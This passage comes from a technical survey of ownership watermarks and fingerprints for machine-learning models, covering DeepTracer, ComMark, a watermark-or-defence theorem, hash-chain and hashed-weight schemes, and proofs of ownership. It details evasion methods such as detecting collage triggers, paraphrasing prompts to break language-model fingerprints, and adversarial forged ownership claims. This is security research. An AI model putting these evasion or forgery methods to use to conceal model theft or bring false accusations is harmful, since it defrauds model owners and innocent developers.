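With this detector in place, the success rate fell to 66.47% on Fashion-MNIST and 84.70% on CIFAR-10, about what one would expect if the server labeled each flagged picture at random. The detectors were also run on stolen copies, which is the closest the experiments came to a joint test. The lowest success rate on these copies was 84.92%, for a CIFAR-10 copy.

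Yang and colleagues treat these results as evidence of robustness, and they are if the server checks each picture separately. But a server can also count how many of a customer's pictures the detector flags. In a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, the detector would flag 0.3 on average from an ordinary customer and 17 from an owner who sends collages. The server could treat five or more flags as a sign of a test and then refuse everything that customer sends. If the flags are independent, this rule would wrongly flag about 1 ordinary batch in 70,000 and miss about 1 test in 17,000. Real customers upload stranger pictures than those in CIFAR-10, so false alarms would be more common in practice, but the gap between 0.3 and 17 is wide.

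An owner can make this harder by spreading the pictures over many accounts, mixing them with ordinary ones, and sending fewer of them. Unmarked models score so low on DeepTracer's test that 100 collages, instead of 2,000, would be enough to recognise a copy that scores 42%.

Spreading the queries wouldn't defeat a filter designed to detect the collages, however, and a thief who knows the method could probably write one in an afternoon. Each collage has four pictures in a fixed layout, so it usually has sharp seams along its horizontal and vertical centre lines. Few ordinary photographs have both. A server could measure the jump in colour across those two lines and compare it with the jumps elsewhere in the picture. When it finds both seams, it could enlarge one quarter and classify only that, which would usually give the class of an ordinary photograph instead of the watermark's label. Because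 this crops only the suspicious pictures, it avoids the loss of accuracy that made cropping impractical in Yang and colleagues' test.

### Compression as the trigger

A faint trigger spread across the whole picture is harder to spot or crop out. *ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as DeepTracer, uses compression as the trigger. The marked model classifies an ordinary picture correctly, but gives a preset label if the owner has first compressed the picture in a particular way.

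The compression resembles JPEG. The owner separates brightness from colour, divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 numbers that describe its patterns, from broad shading to fine detail. Each number F is then rounded to a multiple of a step size Q:

F_q = round(F/Q) × Q.

The steps are larger for fine detail, and a quality setting between 0 and 100 scales them all. At quality 50, a fine-detail value of 40 with a step of 99 becomes 0, which removes that detail. At quality 90, the step shrinks to 19.8 and the value becomes 39.6, almost unchanged. The owner converts the blocks back into a picture, which looks nearly the same to a person.

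The owner also trains the model on altered pictures to prepare it for a server that changes the queries. The alterations include cropping, rotation, scaling, noise, blur, changes in brightness, coarser colours and two other compression formats. Altered triggers keep the preset label and altered ordinary pictures keep their true labels, so the model must learn to distinguish the owner's compression from these alterations. In a CIFAR-10 test without alterations, the marked model gave the preset label for every trigger picture. Its accuracy was 88.12%, compared with 89.79% for an unmarked model.

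A server that tried to block verification by recompressing every upload as JPEG at a similar quality could add the trigger to its customers' pictures, which would then get the preset label too. Honest users of the model face a similar risk because many people upload JPEG files, but ComMark reports no false triggering under the conditions tested.

The tradeoff for the owner is a very small key. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the attacker knows that the trigger is compression and has to find only the quality setting and the label. Trying 100 settings with 20 pictures each takes 2,000 queries, and the answers reveal the label. Training the watermark to survive known alterations also doesn't guarantee that it will survive others. For example, a server could pass uploads through an image model that redraws the fine detail the trigger removes.

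### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

These examples suggest an arms race in which owners make their tests look more ordinary and servers try to find better ways to detect them. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about how such a contest can end. For every classification task that is feasible to learn, at least one of three things exists: a watermark, a defence against misleading inputs, or a set of inputs that misleads every classifier trainable with given resources.

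They define all three as protocols between a verifier and a prover. In the watermark protocol, the verifier is the owner and the prover is the suspect's server. The verifier trains a classifier f and prepares a batch of q queries. The prover receives all of f, weights included, along with the whole batch, and returns an answer to each query. The definition has four conditions, with ε as the allowed error rate:

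- Correctness: f is wrong on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
- Uniqueness: some prover with the verifier's resources can answer the batch with an error of at most 2ε. This stands for somebody who trained an independent model.
- Unremovability: every prover with the suspect's smaller resources gets more than 2ε of the answers wrong.
- Undetectability: no such prover can reliably tell the batch from ordinary queries.

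Unremovability here covers changes to both the model and the queries, because the prover may do anything its resources allow with f and the batch. It can retrain f, blur the queries, compare them with each other, or combine these methods. Refusing to answer doesn't help the prover much either, because if it can't recognise the test queries, it has to refuse ordinary customers about as often.

This definition treats a high error rate as evidence of theft. The owner's secret is a batch of queries that the stolen model gets wrong, and the thief can neither recognise the batch nor correct the answers. A server that answers at random also fails the test, so the definition needs no separate limit on service quality. However, an honest company with a poor model could also fail, because uniqueness guarantees only that some independent prover passes.

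In the defence protocol, the prover trains a model f and shows it to the verifier, who acts as the attacker and replies with a batch of queries. The prover must raise an alarm if f would answer more than a fraction 7ε of the batch incorrectly, but must not raise one on ordinary batches. In a transferable attack, neither side has to supply a model. The verifier sends a batch that looks ordinary, but every prover within the resource limit answers more than a fraction 2ε of it incorrectly.

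### The resource bounds

Głuch and colleagues measure resources by the size of a Boolean circuit, which is the number of AND, OR and NOT gates a computation needs. This is roughly the running time on a machine that performs one operation at a time. For a size S, the theorem guarantees that at least one row of this table holds.

| What exists | Verifier's size | Prover's size |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | smaller than √S/log S |
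| Defence | smaller than √S/log S | about S |
| Transferable attack | S | S |

"Smaller" here means growing more slowly as the inputs get longer. In the first two rows, the party building the protection therefore needs more than the square of the other party's resources. With S = 10¹², √S/log S is about 25,000.

The square comes from the proof, which goes as follows:

1. Set up a game between all verifier circuits and all prover circuits of size s, where s is about √S/log S. A coin toss decides whether the prover gets the verifier's batch or an ordinary one. On the verifier's batch, the prover scores by answering well or by raising an alarm. On an ordinary batch, it has to answer well and stay silent. It also scores if the verifier's classifier is inaccurate.
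2. Each side has a finite number of circuits, so by a classical theorem of game theory both have best strategies, which choose among the circuits at random. A nearly best strategy needs only about s log s different circuits. Together they have a size of about s² times some logarithms, which fits within S.
3. If the prover's best strategy scores at least 19/24 of the time, turn it into a defence. The prover trains its own f, runs the strategy on the incoming batch, and raises an alarm if the strategy does, or if its answers differ from f's on more than 3ε of the queries.
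4. If the prover scores less often than that, the verifier's batch is hard to recognise and hard to answer. Check whether a prover with more resources, who trains a model from scratch, can answer it. If so, the batch and f form a watermark. If not, the batch misleads everyone, and the verifier can discard f and use the batch as a transferable attack.

These guarantees are weak. In the watermark case, a thief may answer the batch well up to 19/24 of the time (79%), while a suitable independent prover does so at least 21/24 of the time (88%). A court would need a far wider gap between the two, and the cryptographic definitions elsewhere in this field require the thief's chance of success to be negligible. The owner's classifier also meets its accuracy target with a probability of only 10/24 (42%).

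The amount of computation required is also impractical. The full version of the theorem assumes that training takes at most about √S/log S steps. For a classifier that takes 10¹⁸ steps to train, S would be about 10⁴⁰. A particular watermark could require much less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists. It also doesn't identify which of the three exists for a given task, and the answer may change with the length of the inputs.

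### A task where every server fails

Głuch and colleagues built a task in which queries hard enough to mislead every classifier are not easy to recognise.

The inputs are points spaced evenly around a circle. A secret line through the centre divides them, and each point is labelled by the side it is on. Anyone with labelled points can estimate the line's position, but K examples usually leave it uncertain by about 1/K of the circle.

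Half of the inputs arrive as plain points and the other half arrive encrypted. The encryption is fully homomorphic, which means a server can compute on an encrypted point without decrypting it. The server can therefore work out which side the point is on and return an encrypted answer that it cannot read.

The attacker learns roughly where the line is from the plain points, chooses new points very close to it and encrypts them. These make up half of the batch, as usual, and random plain points make up the other half. Suppose that ε is 1% and the server has enough resources to reduce its overall error to 0.1%. Nearly all of its errors are close to the line. If the attacker draws points from the 1% of the circle closest to the line, the server gets about 10% of those wrong. That is 5% of the whole batch, which is above the limit of 2ε, or 2%. The server would have to break the encryption to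 notice that the encrypted points are concentrated near the line.

The attacker here can need fewer resources than the server, because the attacker's resources grow roughly as 1/ε, or 1/ε^1.3 in the full proof, while the server's grow as 1/ε². With the constants in the full proof, however, the attacker needs fewer resources only when ε is below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. One label also has many encryptions, so a query can have many correct answers, which puts the task slightly outside the kind of classification that the main theorem covers. Głuch and colleagues also show that any task with a transferable attack must contain a pair of distributions that are far apart but that no one with limited resources can distinguish. Such pairs are a basic ingredient of cryptography, which suggests that simple tasks have no transferable attacks.

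### What the theorem means for a server that looks for tests

If the task has a watermark in the sense of Głuch and colleagues, a server with few resources cannot reliably recognise the owner's queries. This theorem applies only to queries that look like ordinary inputs, so it doesn't protect owners who use abstract images or four-part collages. Ordinary pictures with changed labels come closer to meeting the condition, but a server with a second model can still notice them.

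If the task has a defence, a server with enough resources can recognise any batch that would cause it many errors, including an ownership test based on errors. But the server in this protocol has trained its own accurate classifier from labelled data, and a thief who can do that has little need for the stolen model. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a thief with fewer resources could filter out ownership tests, though a badly designed mark might still allow this.

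Głuch and colleagues prove that a defence exists, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, when the true rule belongs to a class with a limited VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way, and for lines through the centre of a circle it is 2. The server trains a classifier that may decline to answer, and raises an alarm if the classifier declines too many queries in a batch. The proof uses batches of d(log d)²/ε³ queries for a VC dimension of d. With d = 1,000,000, a modest figure for a neural network, and ε = 0.06, a batch would need about a trillion queries, so no ownership test would be large enough for the proof to apply.

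A server can't recognise queries made with a transferable attack, but an honest owner can't use them to show that a model was stolen, because independent models fail on them as often as stolen ones. A dishonest accuser might use these failures to claim that an independent model was stolen.

### Prompts sent to language models

The proof doesn't automatically extend to models that generate text or images. In classification, anyone who can produce the right label can also check whether a given label is right, but for generative models, writing a good answer to a prompt and judging an answer are separate problems. Głuch and colleagues conjecture a version of the theorem for generative models but don't prove it.

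A language-model service has more opportunities to interfere with test queries than an image classifier does. Services routinely wrap a customer's prompt in their own instructions, screen it for abuse and check the reply before sending it. A thief can add a filter for ownership tests at any of these steps. The attacks that defeated most of the language-model fingerprints in the 2025 study described earlier work mainly in this way.

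Prompts made of rare tokens are probably the easiest to catch, because a server can use a small language model to flag highly improbable text. Natural-sounding questions would get past that filter, but a server that paraphrased every prompt before answering could still break a mark that depends on exact wording. Most customers would hardly notice careful paraphrasing, though it could damage requests about code or quotations, where exact wording matters. A mark tied to a prompt's meaning should survive paraphrasing better, but it would also respond to more prompts the owner didn't choose, so a thief could more easily find it by accident.

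## False claims of ownership

Passing an ownership test is evidence of theft only if a dishonest accuser could not also pass it. The accuser might never have owned the model, and the accused might have trained it honestly. Adi and colleagues define two games to cover two kinds of false claim.

In the game for non-trivial ownership, the cheat prepares keys in advance and hopes that they will fit a model that appears later:

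1. The attacker outputs a pair of keys, mk′ and vk′.
2. The challenger runs the honest protocol, which produces a marked model M̂.
3. The attacker wins if Verify(mk′, vk′, M̂) = 1.

In the game for unforgeability, the cheat tries to pass under the real owner's published key:

1. The challenger runs the honest protocol and gives the attacker the marked model M̂, the verification key vk and access to the ground-truth function f.
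2. The attacker outputs a marking key mk′ and a model M′.
3. The attacker wins if Verify(mk′, vk, M′) = 1.

A scheme has a given property if every efficient attacker wins the corresponding game with only negligible probability. In the unforgeability game, the attacker may submit any model, including one it has trained to give any labels it chooses, but it must also open the owner's commitments. The reduction described earlier shows that any successful forger could be used to open one commitment to two different values, which the binding property makes infeasible.

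This proof protects the owner's published key, but it doesn't stop an attacker from publishing their own key and training it into a stolen copy of the model.

### Second marks and dates

Adding a second watermark to a model that already has one is called ownership piracy, or an ambiguity attack, because two people can then pass the ownership test on the same model. If a scheme makes watermarks hard to remove, the pirate's watermark is hard to remove too. Adi and colleagues say that the original watermark should at least survive, and that ideally a judge could distinguish the new watermark from the original or easily remove the new one. They leave piracy out of their theory because an easily removable watermark would contradict the requirement of unremovability.

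They did test it, however, by training 100 new trigger images into networks that had carried a mark from the start, using as many passes as for the original mark. They then fine-tuned all the layers. The networks still matched the original images, in some cases better than before, but matched far fewer of the new ones. This agrees with their finding that a mark added to a finished network is weaker. The result may not help a judge much, because a pirate has no reason to fine-tune the model after adding a second mark and can present a file in which both marks work. The judge could fine-tune the file to see which mark fades, but a pirate who expected this could train the second mark for longer.

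Yang and colleagues tested an attack in which a pirate with the owner's training data used a fifth of it to embed a counterfeit mark and the rest to copy the model. DeepTracer's mark scored between 95.15% and 100% on the copies. The counterfeit scored close to chance, with 11.16% on Fashion-MNIST, 9.79% on CIFAR-10 and 0.89% on CIFAR-100. The pirate had therefore failed to embed a working mark, so the experiment provides little evidence about disputes between two working marks.

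Comparing dates settles most disputes over false ownership claims. If the owner publishes a commitment to the key before releasing the model, anyone who steals the model can only publish a commitment with a later date. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the accuser commits to their identity, model and trigger set together, so that nobody else can claim the commitment as their own.

Dating the key also helps defeat a false claimant who builds a key from a finished model, for instance by querying the model until they have a hundred images it misclassifies. To reject this claim, the judge has to know that the model is older than the key, so the accused needs proof of the model's date too. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a time-stamped commitment, so honest developers would have to prove their release dates in some other way.

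Dates prove only which commitment came first. An employee who takes an unregistered model can register it before the owner does, so the owner should publish the commitment before anyone outside the team receives the model.

### How many triggers are enough

Timestamping keys doesn't stop the cheater in the non-trivial ownership game, who publishes commitments to keys early and waits for a model that fits one. Commitments are very easy to publish, so the cheater can post millions. The chance that any one key fits an unrelated model therefore has to be tiny, and Adi and colleagues aim for at most 2⁻ⁿ.

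Suppose that the trigger set has m abstract images and the classifier has |L| labels. If an unrelated model labels each image at random, it matches each committed label with probability 1/|L|. Verify requires at least (1 − ε)m matches. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of m independent results between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by δ or more with probability at most e^(−2mδ²). Here δ is the gap between the required and expected shares of matches, 1 − ε − 1/|L|. Requiring the bound to be at most 2⁻ⁿ gives

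m ≥ n ln 2 / (2(1 − ε − 1/|L|)²).

For 128-bit security with ten labels and ε = 0.1, the gap is 0.8 and the right-hand side is 88.7/1.28 = 69.3, so 70 triggers are enough. The preprint of the 2018 paper has a different formula, presumably by mistake, with 1/|L| + ε − 1 in the denominator. In this example that term is −0.8, which makes the bound negative, so the formula sets no minimum number of triggers.

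Even 70 triggers are more than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose. With 50 triggers, the exact probability of at least 45 matches is 1.3 × 10⁻³⁹, which is below 2⁻¹²⁸ (2.9 × 10⁻³⁹). The 100 images in the experiments are therefore more than enough if unrelated models' outputs on them are random.

Real models don't answer quite at random. Yang and colleagues tested a watermark that gives one shared label to a set of unrelated pictures. Random answers would match that label about 10% of the time on a ten-class task, but an unmarked model matched it 18.56% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.10% on Fashion-MNIST. This bias matters little to an honest owner who draws a separate random label for each image, because even a model that classifies every abstract picture as a frog would match only about ten of 100 random labels. But a cheat who expects that bias can commit to "frog" for every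 image, and Verify cannot check whether a claimant drew the labels at random.

### DeepTracer's uniqueness conditions

Under DeepTracer's uniqueness requirement, an unmarked model must fail the owner's test, which protects honest developers. The marked model must also fail a test built from another pattern, which protects the owner.

Yang and colleagues argue that unmarked models fail verification. They first estimate the chance that another developer trains the same mark by accident, which would require combining the same four of K classes and choosing the same label. They put this chance at 1/(K × C(K,4)), or about 1 in 2,100 for ten classes. Because this is unlikely, they treat an unmarked model's answers to the collages as random, so each collage gets the target label with probability 1/K.

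The number of hits then follows a binomial distribution. With 2,000 collages and ten classes, an unmarked model would average 200 hits, and the threshold is 400. They give the probability of reaching it only as "≈ 0", but a standard result, the Chernoff bound, gives a number:

exp(−2000 × [0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9)]) = exp(−88.8) ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

This would be enough for 128-bit security, or very nearly, and the exact probability is even smaller, about 10⁻⁴⁰. With only 100 collages and the same 20% threshold, the probability would be about 1 in 500.

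Both figures assume that the model's answers are independent, which is doubtful. The collages all have the same layout, the same four source classes and the same target label. If this shared pattern leads a model to give nearly every collage the same label, the 2,000 pictures amount to a single trial. The chance of a false accusation would then be close to 1 in 10, and adding more collages wouldn't reduce it. However, the owner chooses the label that an unmarked model is least likely to give, which should bring the risk well below 1 in 10, by an amount that depends on how closely other models resemble that one.

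Measurements are more informative here than the formula. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in nine ways and tested each with the owner's collages:

| Training of the unrelated model | Collages given the target label |
|---|---|
| Similar pictures from another dataset | 0.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06% |
| CIFAR-10 with blended pictures (MixUp) | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10 with patches pasted between pictures (CutMix) | 4.50% |
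| CIFAR-10 with several distortions mixed together (AugMix) | 0.04% |
| Composite watermark, made from two classes | 6.58% |
| MEA-Defender watermark | 5.93% |
| DeepTracer with other source classes and another label | 7.64% |
| DeepTracer with the same source classes and another label | 3.29% |

None of the models scored near 20%, but their scores aren't close to the 10% that random answers would give, and they vary by a factor of almost 200. The scores are highest for models trained on pictures made by joining other pictures, which suggests that a model's treatment of the pattern matters more than chance. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, got similar results and reported a false positive rate of zero, but didn't say how many models they had trained. Even 300 models without a false positive would show only that the rate is probably below 1%. The results are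 reassuring for ordinary models, but they don't show that the probability of a false positive is negligible.

### A fake key with correct labels

DeepTracer's protocol as written doesn't prevent the marked model from passing an outsider's test. The argument to the contrary assumes that a picture made by an outsider gets the target label with probability at most 1/K, but an outsider who chooses both the pictures and the labels can make that probability much higher.

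DeepTracer's Verify counts how many test pictures get the expected label and compares the share with a 20% threshold. It doesn't check that the expected labels are wrong for the pictures, so a cheat can submit 2,000 ordinary photographs with their correct labels, such as cats labelled "cat". The watermarked CIFAR-10 classifier labels 85.59% of ordinary pictures correctly, so it would pass, as would any competent classifier for the same task. If the rules required a single target label, the cheat could submit 2,000 photographs of frogs, all labelled "frog".

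Adi and colleagues' Verify algorithm blocks this trick by requiring every label to differ from the ground truth. A judge using DeepTracer could require every picture to be a collage of images from four classes, none of which is the target class.

For some schemes, a judge can't require the triggers to have wrong labels. Liu and colleagues point out that correctly labelled inputs also pass the tests of two other watermarks, Frontier-Stitching and Blackmarks. In Frontier-Stitching, the owner makes small changes to pictures so that models tend to misclassify them, then trains the marked model to classify them correctly. The genuine triggers therefore have correct labels, so the judge would have to check that other models misclassify them.

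### Adversarial examples as keys

Requiring wrong labels doesn't stop a cheat who can find pictures that nearly every model gets wrong. The cheat can use adversarial examples, which are pictures changed so slightly that a person still sees the same thing but a model gives a different answer. Examples made to fool one model often fool others trained for the same task.

Liu and colleagues used this to build false claims. Their accuser proceeds as follows:

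1. Train a model on data of the same kind as the future suspect's, and several independent helper models. They used ten helpers for CIFAR-10, eight for a ten-class selection from ImageNet and two for photographs of faces.
2. Take 100 ordinary pictures. In 100 small steps, change each pixel in the direction that most increases the combined error of all the models, never moving it more than 16 brightness levels from its original value.
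3. Commit to the altered pictures, their wrong labels and the accuser's model, and have the commitment time-stamped.
4. Wait until somebody else trains a model for the task, then accuse them of theft.

If a scheme fixes the wrong label in advance, the accuser changes the pixels to make that particular label more likely.

The accuser never sees the suspect's model and makes the commitment before the model exists, so comparing dates doesn't expose the fraud. This accuser is the attacker in the non-trivial ownership game. The 2018 proof that such an attacker fails has a gap because it assumes that an accurate model misclassifies only a small fraction ε of the ordinary pictures in the attacker's trigger set. But ε is an average over all ordinary pictures, and a model that misclassifies 6% of them can misclassify nearly all of a hundred that the attacker has selected and altered.

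Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes and attacked six. Four were watermarks, including Adi and colleagues' scheme based on abstract trigger images. The other two were fingerprints, which identify a model by properties it already has. For five of the six, the researchers scored each claim by the share of trigger labels that the suspect's model matched. For the sixth, a fingerprint that checks whether a model learned from the owner's training data, they measured how differently the suspect's model responds to that data and to public data.

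They also considered three ways to set the threshold. A lenient judge uses the highest score among independently trained models, which catches most thieves but makes false claims easy. A strict judge uses the lowest score among known copies of the accuser's model. They think averaging scores from both groups is the most sensible in practice. The table shows their results for the scheme of Adi and colleagues when the accuser and the suspect used different network designs and different training data.

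| Suspect model | Average threshold | Strict threshold | Score of the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Classifier for ten ImageNet classes | 23.5% | 32.0% | 72.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 42.4% | 59.0% | 68.4% |

Amazon Rekognition is a commercial service that can detect facial features. The accuser knew nothing about its design or training data and used a small network trained on CelebA, a dataset of faces. When the accuser and the suspect shared a network design or training data, the scores rose to at least 98% on CIFAR-10 and 84.6% on ImageNet.

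False claims scored above the average threshold for all six schemes on every dataset, and the strict threshold stopped them in only a few cases. One scheme resisted false claims on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because its strict threshold was 100%, which would also clear a thief whose copy missed a single trigger. *DAWN*, which plants its triggers in the answers it gives to customers, resisted in one CIFAR-10 setting, where the false claim scored 69.3% and the strict threshold was 76.0%.

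The original rule from 2018 is stricter still, since it allows a miss rate no higher than the classifier's own error rate. The accuser's face model was 97.8% accurate, so this rule would allow about two misses in 100 and reject the claim against Amazon. It would accept the CIFAR-10 claim, because the accuser's model there was 89.3% accurate, which allows ten misses in 100. A strict rule also fails to catch many thieves, since some of the marked networks that Adi and colleagues retrained for new tasks matched 72% of their triggers or fewer.

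The whole attack takes less than four hours for CIFAR-10, including about 14 minutes to alter the pictures on one graphics processor and 18 minutes to train each helper model. The accuser's model can also be less accurate than the suspect's. An accuser with a 75% accurate CIFAR-10 model could beat the average thresholds of all six schemes against a suspect whose model was 86.3% accurate. The accuser does need data that resembles the suspect's, which may protect models trained on rare or private data, though Liu and colleagues didn't test that case.

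### What a judge could do

These frauds work because the accuser controls how the trigger set is made. A judge could train several unrelated models and run the triggers on them. If the test identifies all of them as stolen, something is wrong with the triggers. This should catch the attack above, although an accuser who can bring many claims might learn enough about the judge's models to design triggers that don't flag them. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of claims or making them expensive. The judge also needs dated triggers. Without dates, the accuser can query the suspect's model and make triggers that fool only that model, so testing the judge's models would not reveal the fraud. For a large language model, training even one comparison model would cost too much, so a judge would have to borrow models from other developers.

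The judge could also choose the triggers, which would take control away from the accuser. For most fingerprints, the judge would have to do this only when a dispute arises, but for watermarks, every owner would have to involve the judge before each release, even though few releases lead to a dispute. This remedy doesn't suit *DAWN*, whose triggers come from customers' queries. If customers signed their queries, an accuser couldn't alter them later without a customer's help.

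Another idea is to have the accuser prove cryptographically that they followed the scheme's procedure. For watermarks, this proof covers too little, because the accuser can pick adversarial pictures first and then honestly prove every later step.

Developers can partly protect themselves with adversarial training, which means training a model on correctly labeled adversarial examples. In a CIFAR-10 test, it reduced the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5% and the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. But 32.5% is still above the 29.0% average threshold for the scheme of Adi and colleagues. Training also took three to 30 times as long, a burden that falls on the innocent party.

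### Triggers from a hash chain

A hash function can restrict the accuser's choice of triggers without involving a judge in advance. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, have the owner pick a secret seed K and apply a one-way function F again and again to produce L trigger pictures:

B_L = F(K), and B_{i−1} = F(B_i) for i = L, …, 2.

Each trigger picture looks like random noise. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written as a number in base C, where C is the number of classes. With eight classes, the signature becomes an octal number, and its digits become the labels of the trigger pictures in order. The owner trains the model on these pictures and labels. In a dispute, the owner gives the seed to a trusted verifier, who rebuilds the chain of pictures and counts how many of the model's predictions match the labels.

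An adversarial search makes small changes to pixels, but changing one pixel of B_i changes F(B_i) completely, so the picture no longer fits the chain. The cheat also can't work backwards from a desired picture to a seed that would produce it, and so can only guess seeds. With random labels, ten classes and 40 triggers, a guess matches every trigger with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. This should stop both a cheat who fits a key to a finished model and one who prepares transferable examples in advance.

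The cheat must also have no control over the labels. Choi and colleagues give a hash of the owner's name as an example of a signature, but anyone can compute such a hash. A cheat could try many spellings of a name until the hash's digits included more of the labels that models tend to give to noise. Requiring each claimant to use one registered identity would prevent this.

Models can label noise very unevenly, and may never use some classes, so the verifier measures this before setting the threshold. It runs random inputs through the suspect model and records how often each class appears. For classes that haven't appeared, it estimates how many more inputs it would take to see one. The verifier uses these frequencies to calculate the probability of reaching any given number of matches by luck, and sets the threshold to keep that probability below a chosen level.

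The chain also lets an owner reveal the key in stages, disclosing B₁ in one test and B₂ in a later one. Someone who has seen B₁ cannot compute B₂ from it in advance, but can check that F(B₂) = B₁ once B₂ is disclosed. Each stage still needs enough triggers to be convincing, about 39 for 128-bit security with ten classes and no misses. A server that looks for ownership tests could also easily recognise triggers made of pure noise.

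### Hashing a mark in the weights

In NeuralMark, the white-box watermarking scheme from *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, the owner draws a secret matrix K and hashes it to get a 256-bit message b. Training adjusts some of the model's weights so that multiplying them by K reveals b. For an ownership claim to pass, at least 88.28% of the bits read from the weights must match b, and b must be the hash of K.

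The second check targets the forgery described earlier, in which a cheat trains a matrix to read any chosen message out of an unaltered model. In the paper's tests, this forgery reached 100% agreement on both the original weight-based scheme and a newer one called VoteMark. With NeuralMark, every adjustment to the matrix changes its hash, so the message the cheat is aiming for changes unpredictably. Ten random forgeries agreed with NeuralMark's bits about 49% of the time, which is what guessing gives. Ten guesses are too few to show how hard forgery is, so that has to be shown by the calculation.

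If each bit of a forged message matches with probability one half, the probability of at least k matches is

2⁻²⁵⁶ × [C(256,0) + C(256,1) + … + C(256, 256 − k)].

This probability is about 2⁻¹²⁶ when 226 bits (88.28%) match, not below 2⁻¹²⁸ as the paper states. A verifier needs 227 matching bits (88.67%) to get below 2⁻¹²⁸. The paper's error is a factor of about four, which makes no practical difference.

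A greater concern is the formula's assumption that each bit matches with probability one half. In NeuralMark, the hash also determines which weights the verifier reads, so the extracted bits depend partly on the message they should match. Uniformly distributed hashes therefore don't guarantee this probability for every matrix a false claimant might design. A false claimant could look for a matrix that tends to produce whichever message selects the weights. It isn't known whether such a matrix exists, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

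Hashing doesn't prevent piracy, because a pirate can draw a new matrix, hash it and train the result into a stolen copy. In the paper's tests, the pirate's mark always reached 100% agreement, but the owner's mark also survived unless the learning rate was high enough to ruin the model. When the pirate retrained a CIFAR-100 model for CIFAR-10 and gave the new mark 1,000 times the usual weight in training, the owner's mark still had 100% agreement under NeuralMark, compared with 49.60% to 59.37% under three other schemes. A learning rate ten times the usual one for fine-tuning lowered NeuralMark's agreement to 92.18% and the model's accuracy by about two points.

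A judge may face a model file in which the owner's mark and the pirate's mark both verify perfectly. According to the paper, only the owner can produce a version of the model that contains their own mark alone. This test works if the owner has kept that version and the pirate can't afford to train an equivalent model. Dated commitments would settle the matter more simply. NeuralMark allows the owner to hash an identifier together with the matrix, but a date in that identifier is proof only if it comes from a service that neither party controls.

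## Proving ownership without revealing the key

To prove ownership of a suspect model, the owner normally has to reveal the key to someone. In Adi and colleagues' scheme, the judge learns the marking key, and if it leaks after one case, anyone who holds another stolen copy can remove the mark by further training before the next case. Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025), in *PVMark*, describe the same dilemma for watermarks in generated text. A court cannot check the test if the key stays secret, but publishing it helps attackers remove or counterfeit the mark.

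Adi and colleagues call a scheme privately verifiable if the owner can convince an honest third party who doesn't release the keys. A publicly verifiable scheme has a protocol, PVerify, in which the owner holds mk, vk and the model M, and the verifier holds only vk and M. The verifier must reach the same answer as Verify, except with negligible probability, and the owner must be able to use the same vk for many proofs. To show that such a protocol keeps mk secret, cryptographers look for a simulator, an efficient program that imitates the whole conversation using only M, vk and the final answer. If one exists, the verifier can't have learned anything else about mk from the conversation.

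### Judges and disposable keys

Adi and colleagues expect a court to act as the honest party. Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, object that litigation may require the owner to disclose the evidence to several parties, any of whom could leak it. Even a judge who leaks nothing needs the suspect's model file, because testing the model through a web service would reveal the trigger images to the service's operator.

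An owner could instead plant several trigger sets and use up one in each test. The number of tests depends on how many triggers the model can hold without losing accuracy. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, assume that a fingerprint (a secret prompt with a preset response) becomes public and useless after one test. They fitted 24,576 fingerprints into the open language model Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of quality, whereas earlier methods could fit only a few hundred.

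Each response is a single token chosen at random from three plausible but uncommon candidates. An unrelated model therefore gives the right response with probability at most 1/3, and 81 matches out of 81 are enough for 128-bit security. If each test uses 81 fingerprints, 24,576 fingerprints are enough for 303 tests. If a thief's fine-tuning erased half of them, the owner would need about 1,500 per test, so 24,576 would be enough for only 16 tests, and a few hundred would not be enough for one.

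This approach also requires that seeing some triggers doesn't help anyone work out the others. It works for random images with random labels, but not for DeepTracer, because its collages all follow one rule.

### The 2018 public protocol

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An owner could try to prove "I know images and labels that open these commitments, and this model gives those labels to those images". Both parts are ordinary computations, so a proof can cover them. But Verify also checks that the labels are wrong, which requires a person to look at the images.

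Adi and colleagues solve this with a technique called cut-and-choose:

1. The owner prepares 4n trigger images with wrong labels, and commits to every image and label.
2. The verifier tosses a coin for each image-label pair.
3. The owner opens the commitments of every pair that came up heads, about half of them.
4. The verifier checks that the contents match the commitments and that every opened label is wrong.

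With n = 4, for example, there are 16 pairs. A cheat who wants to claim a rival's unmarked classifier labels some of the images correctly, since the rival's model will match those labels. The verifier catches the cheat if any of these pairs is opened. With k such pairs, the cheat escapes only if all k coins come up tails, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ.

| Correct labels among the 16 pairs | Chance of being caught | If not caught, average share of unopened pairs that the rival's model matches |
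|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93.8% | about 40% |
| 8 | 99.6% | about 67% |
| 12 | 99.98% | about 86% |
| 16 | 99.998% | 100% |

A cheat who uses fewer correct labels is harder to catch, but the rival's model then fails the test on the unopened pairs. The cheat passes both checks only if every correctly labelled pair stays unopened and every wrongly labelled pair is opened. Ignoring lucky matches, the chance of this is 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536, whatever mixture of labels the cheat chooses.

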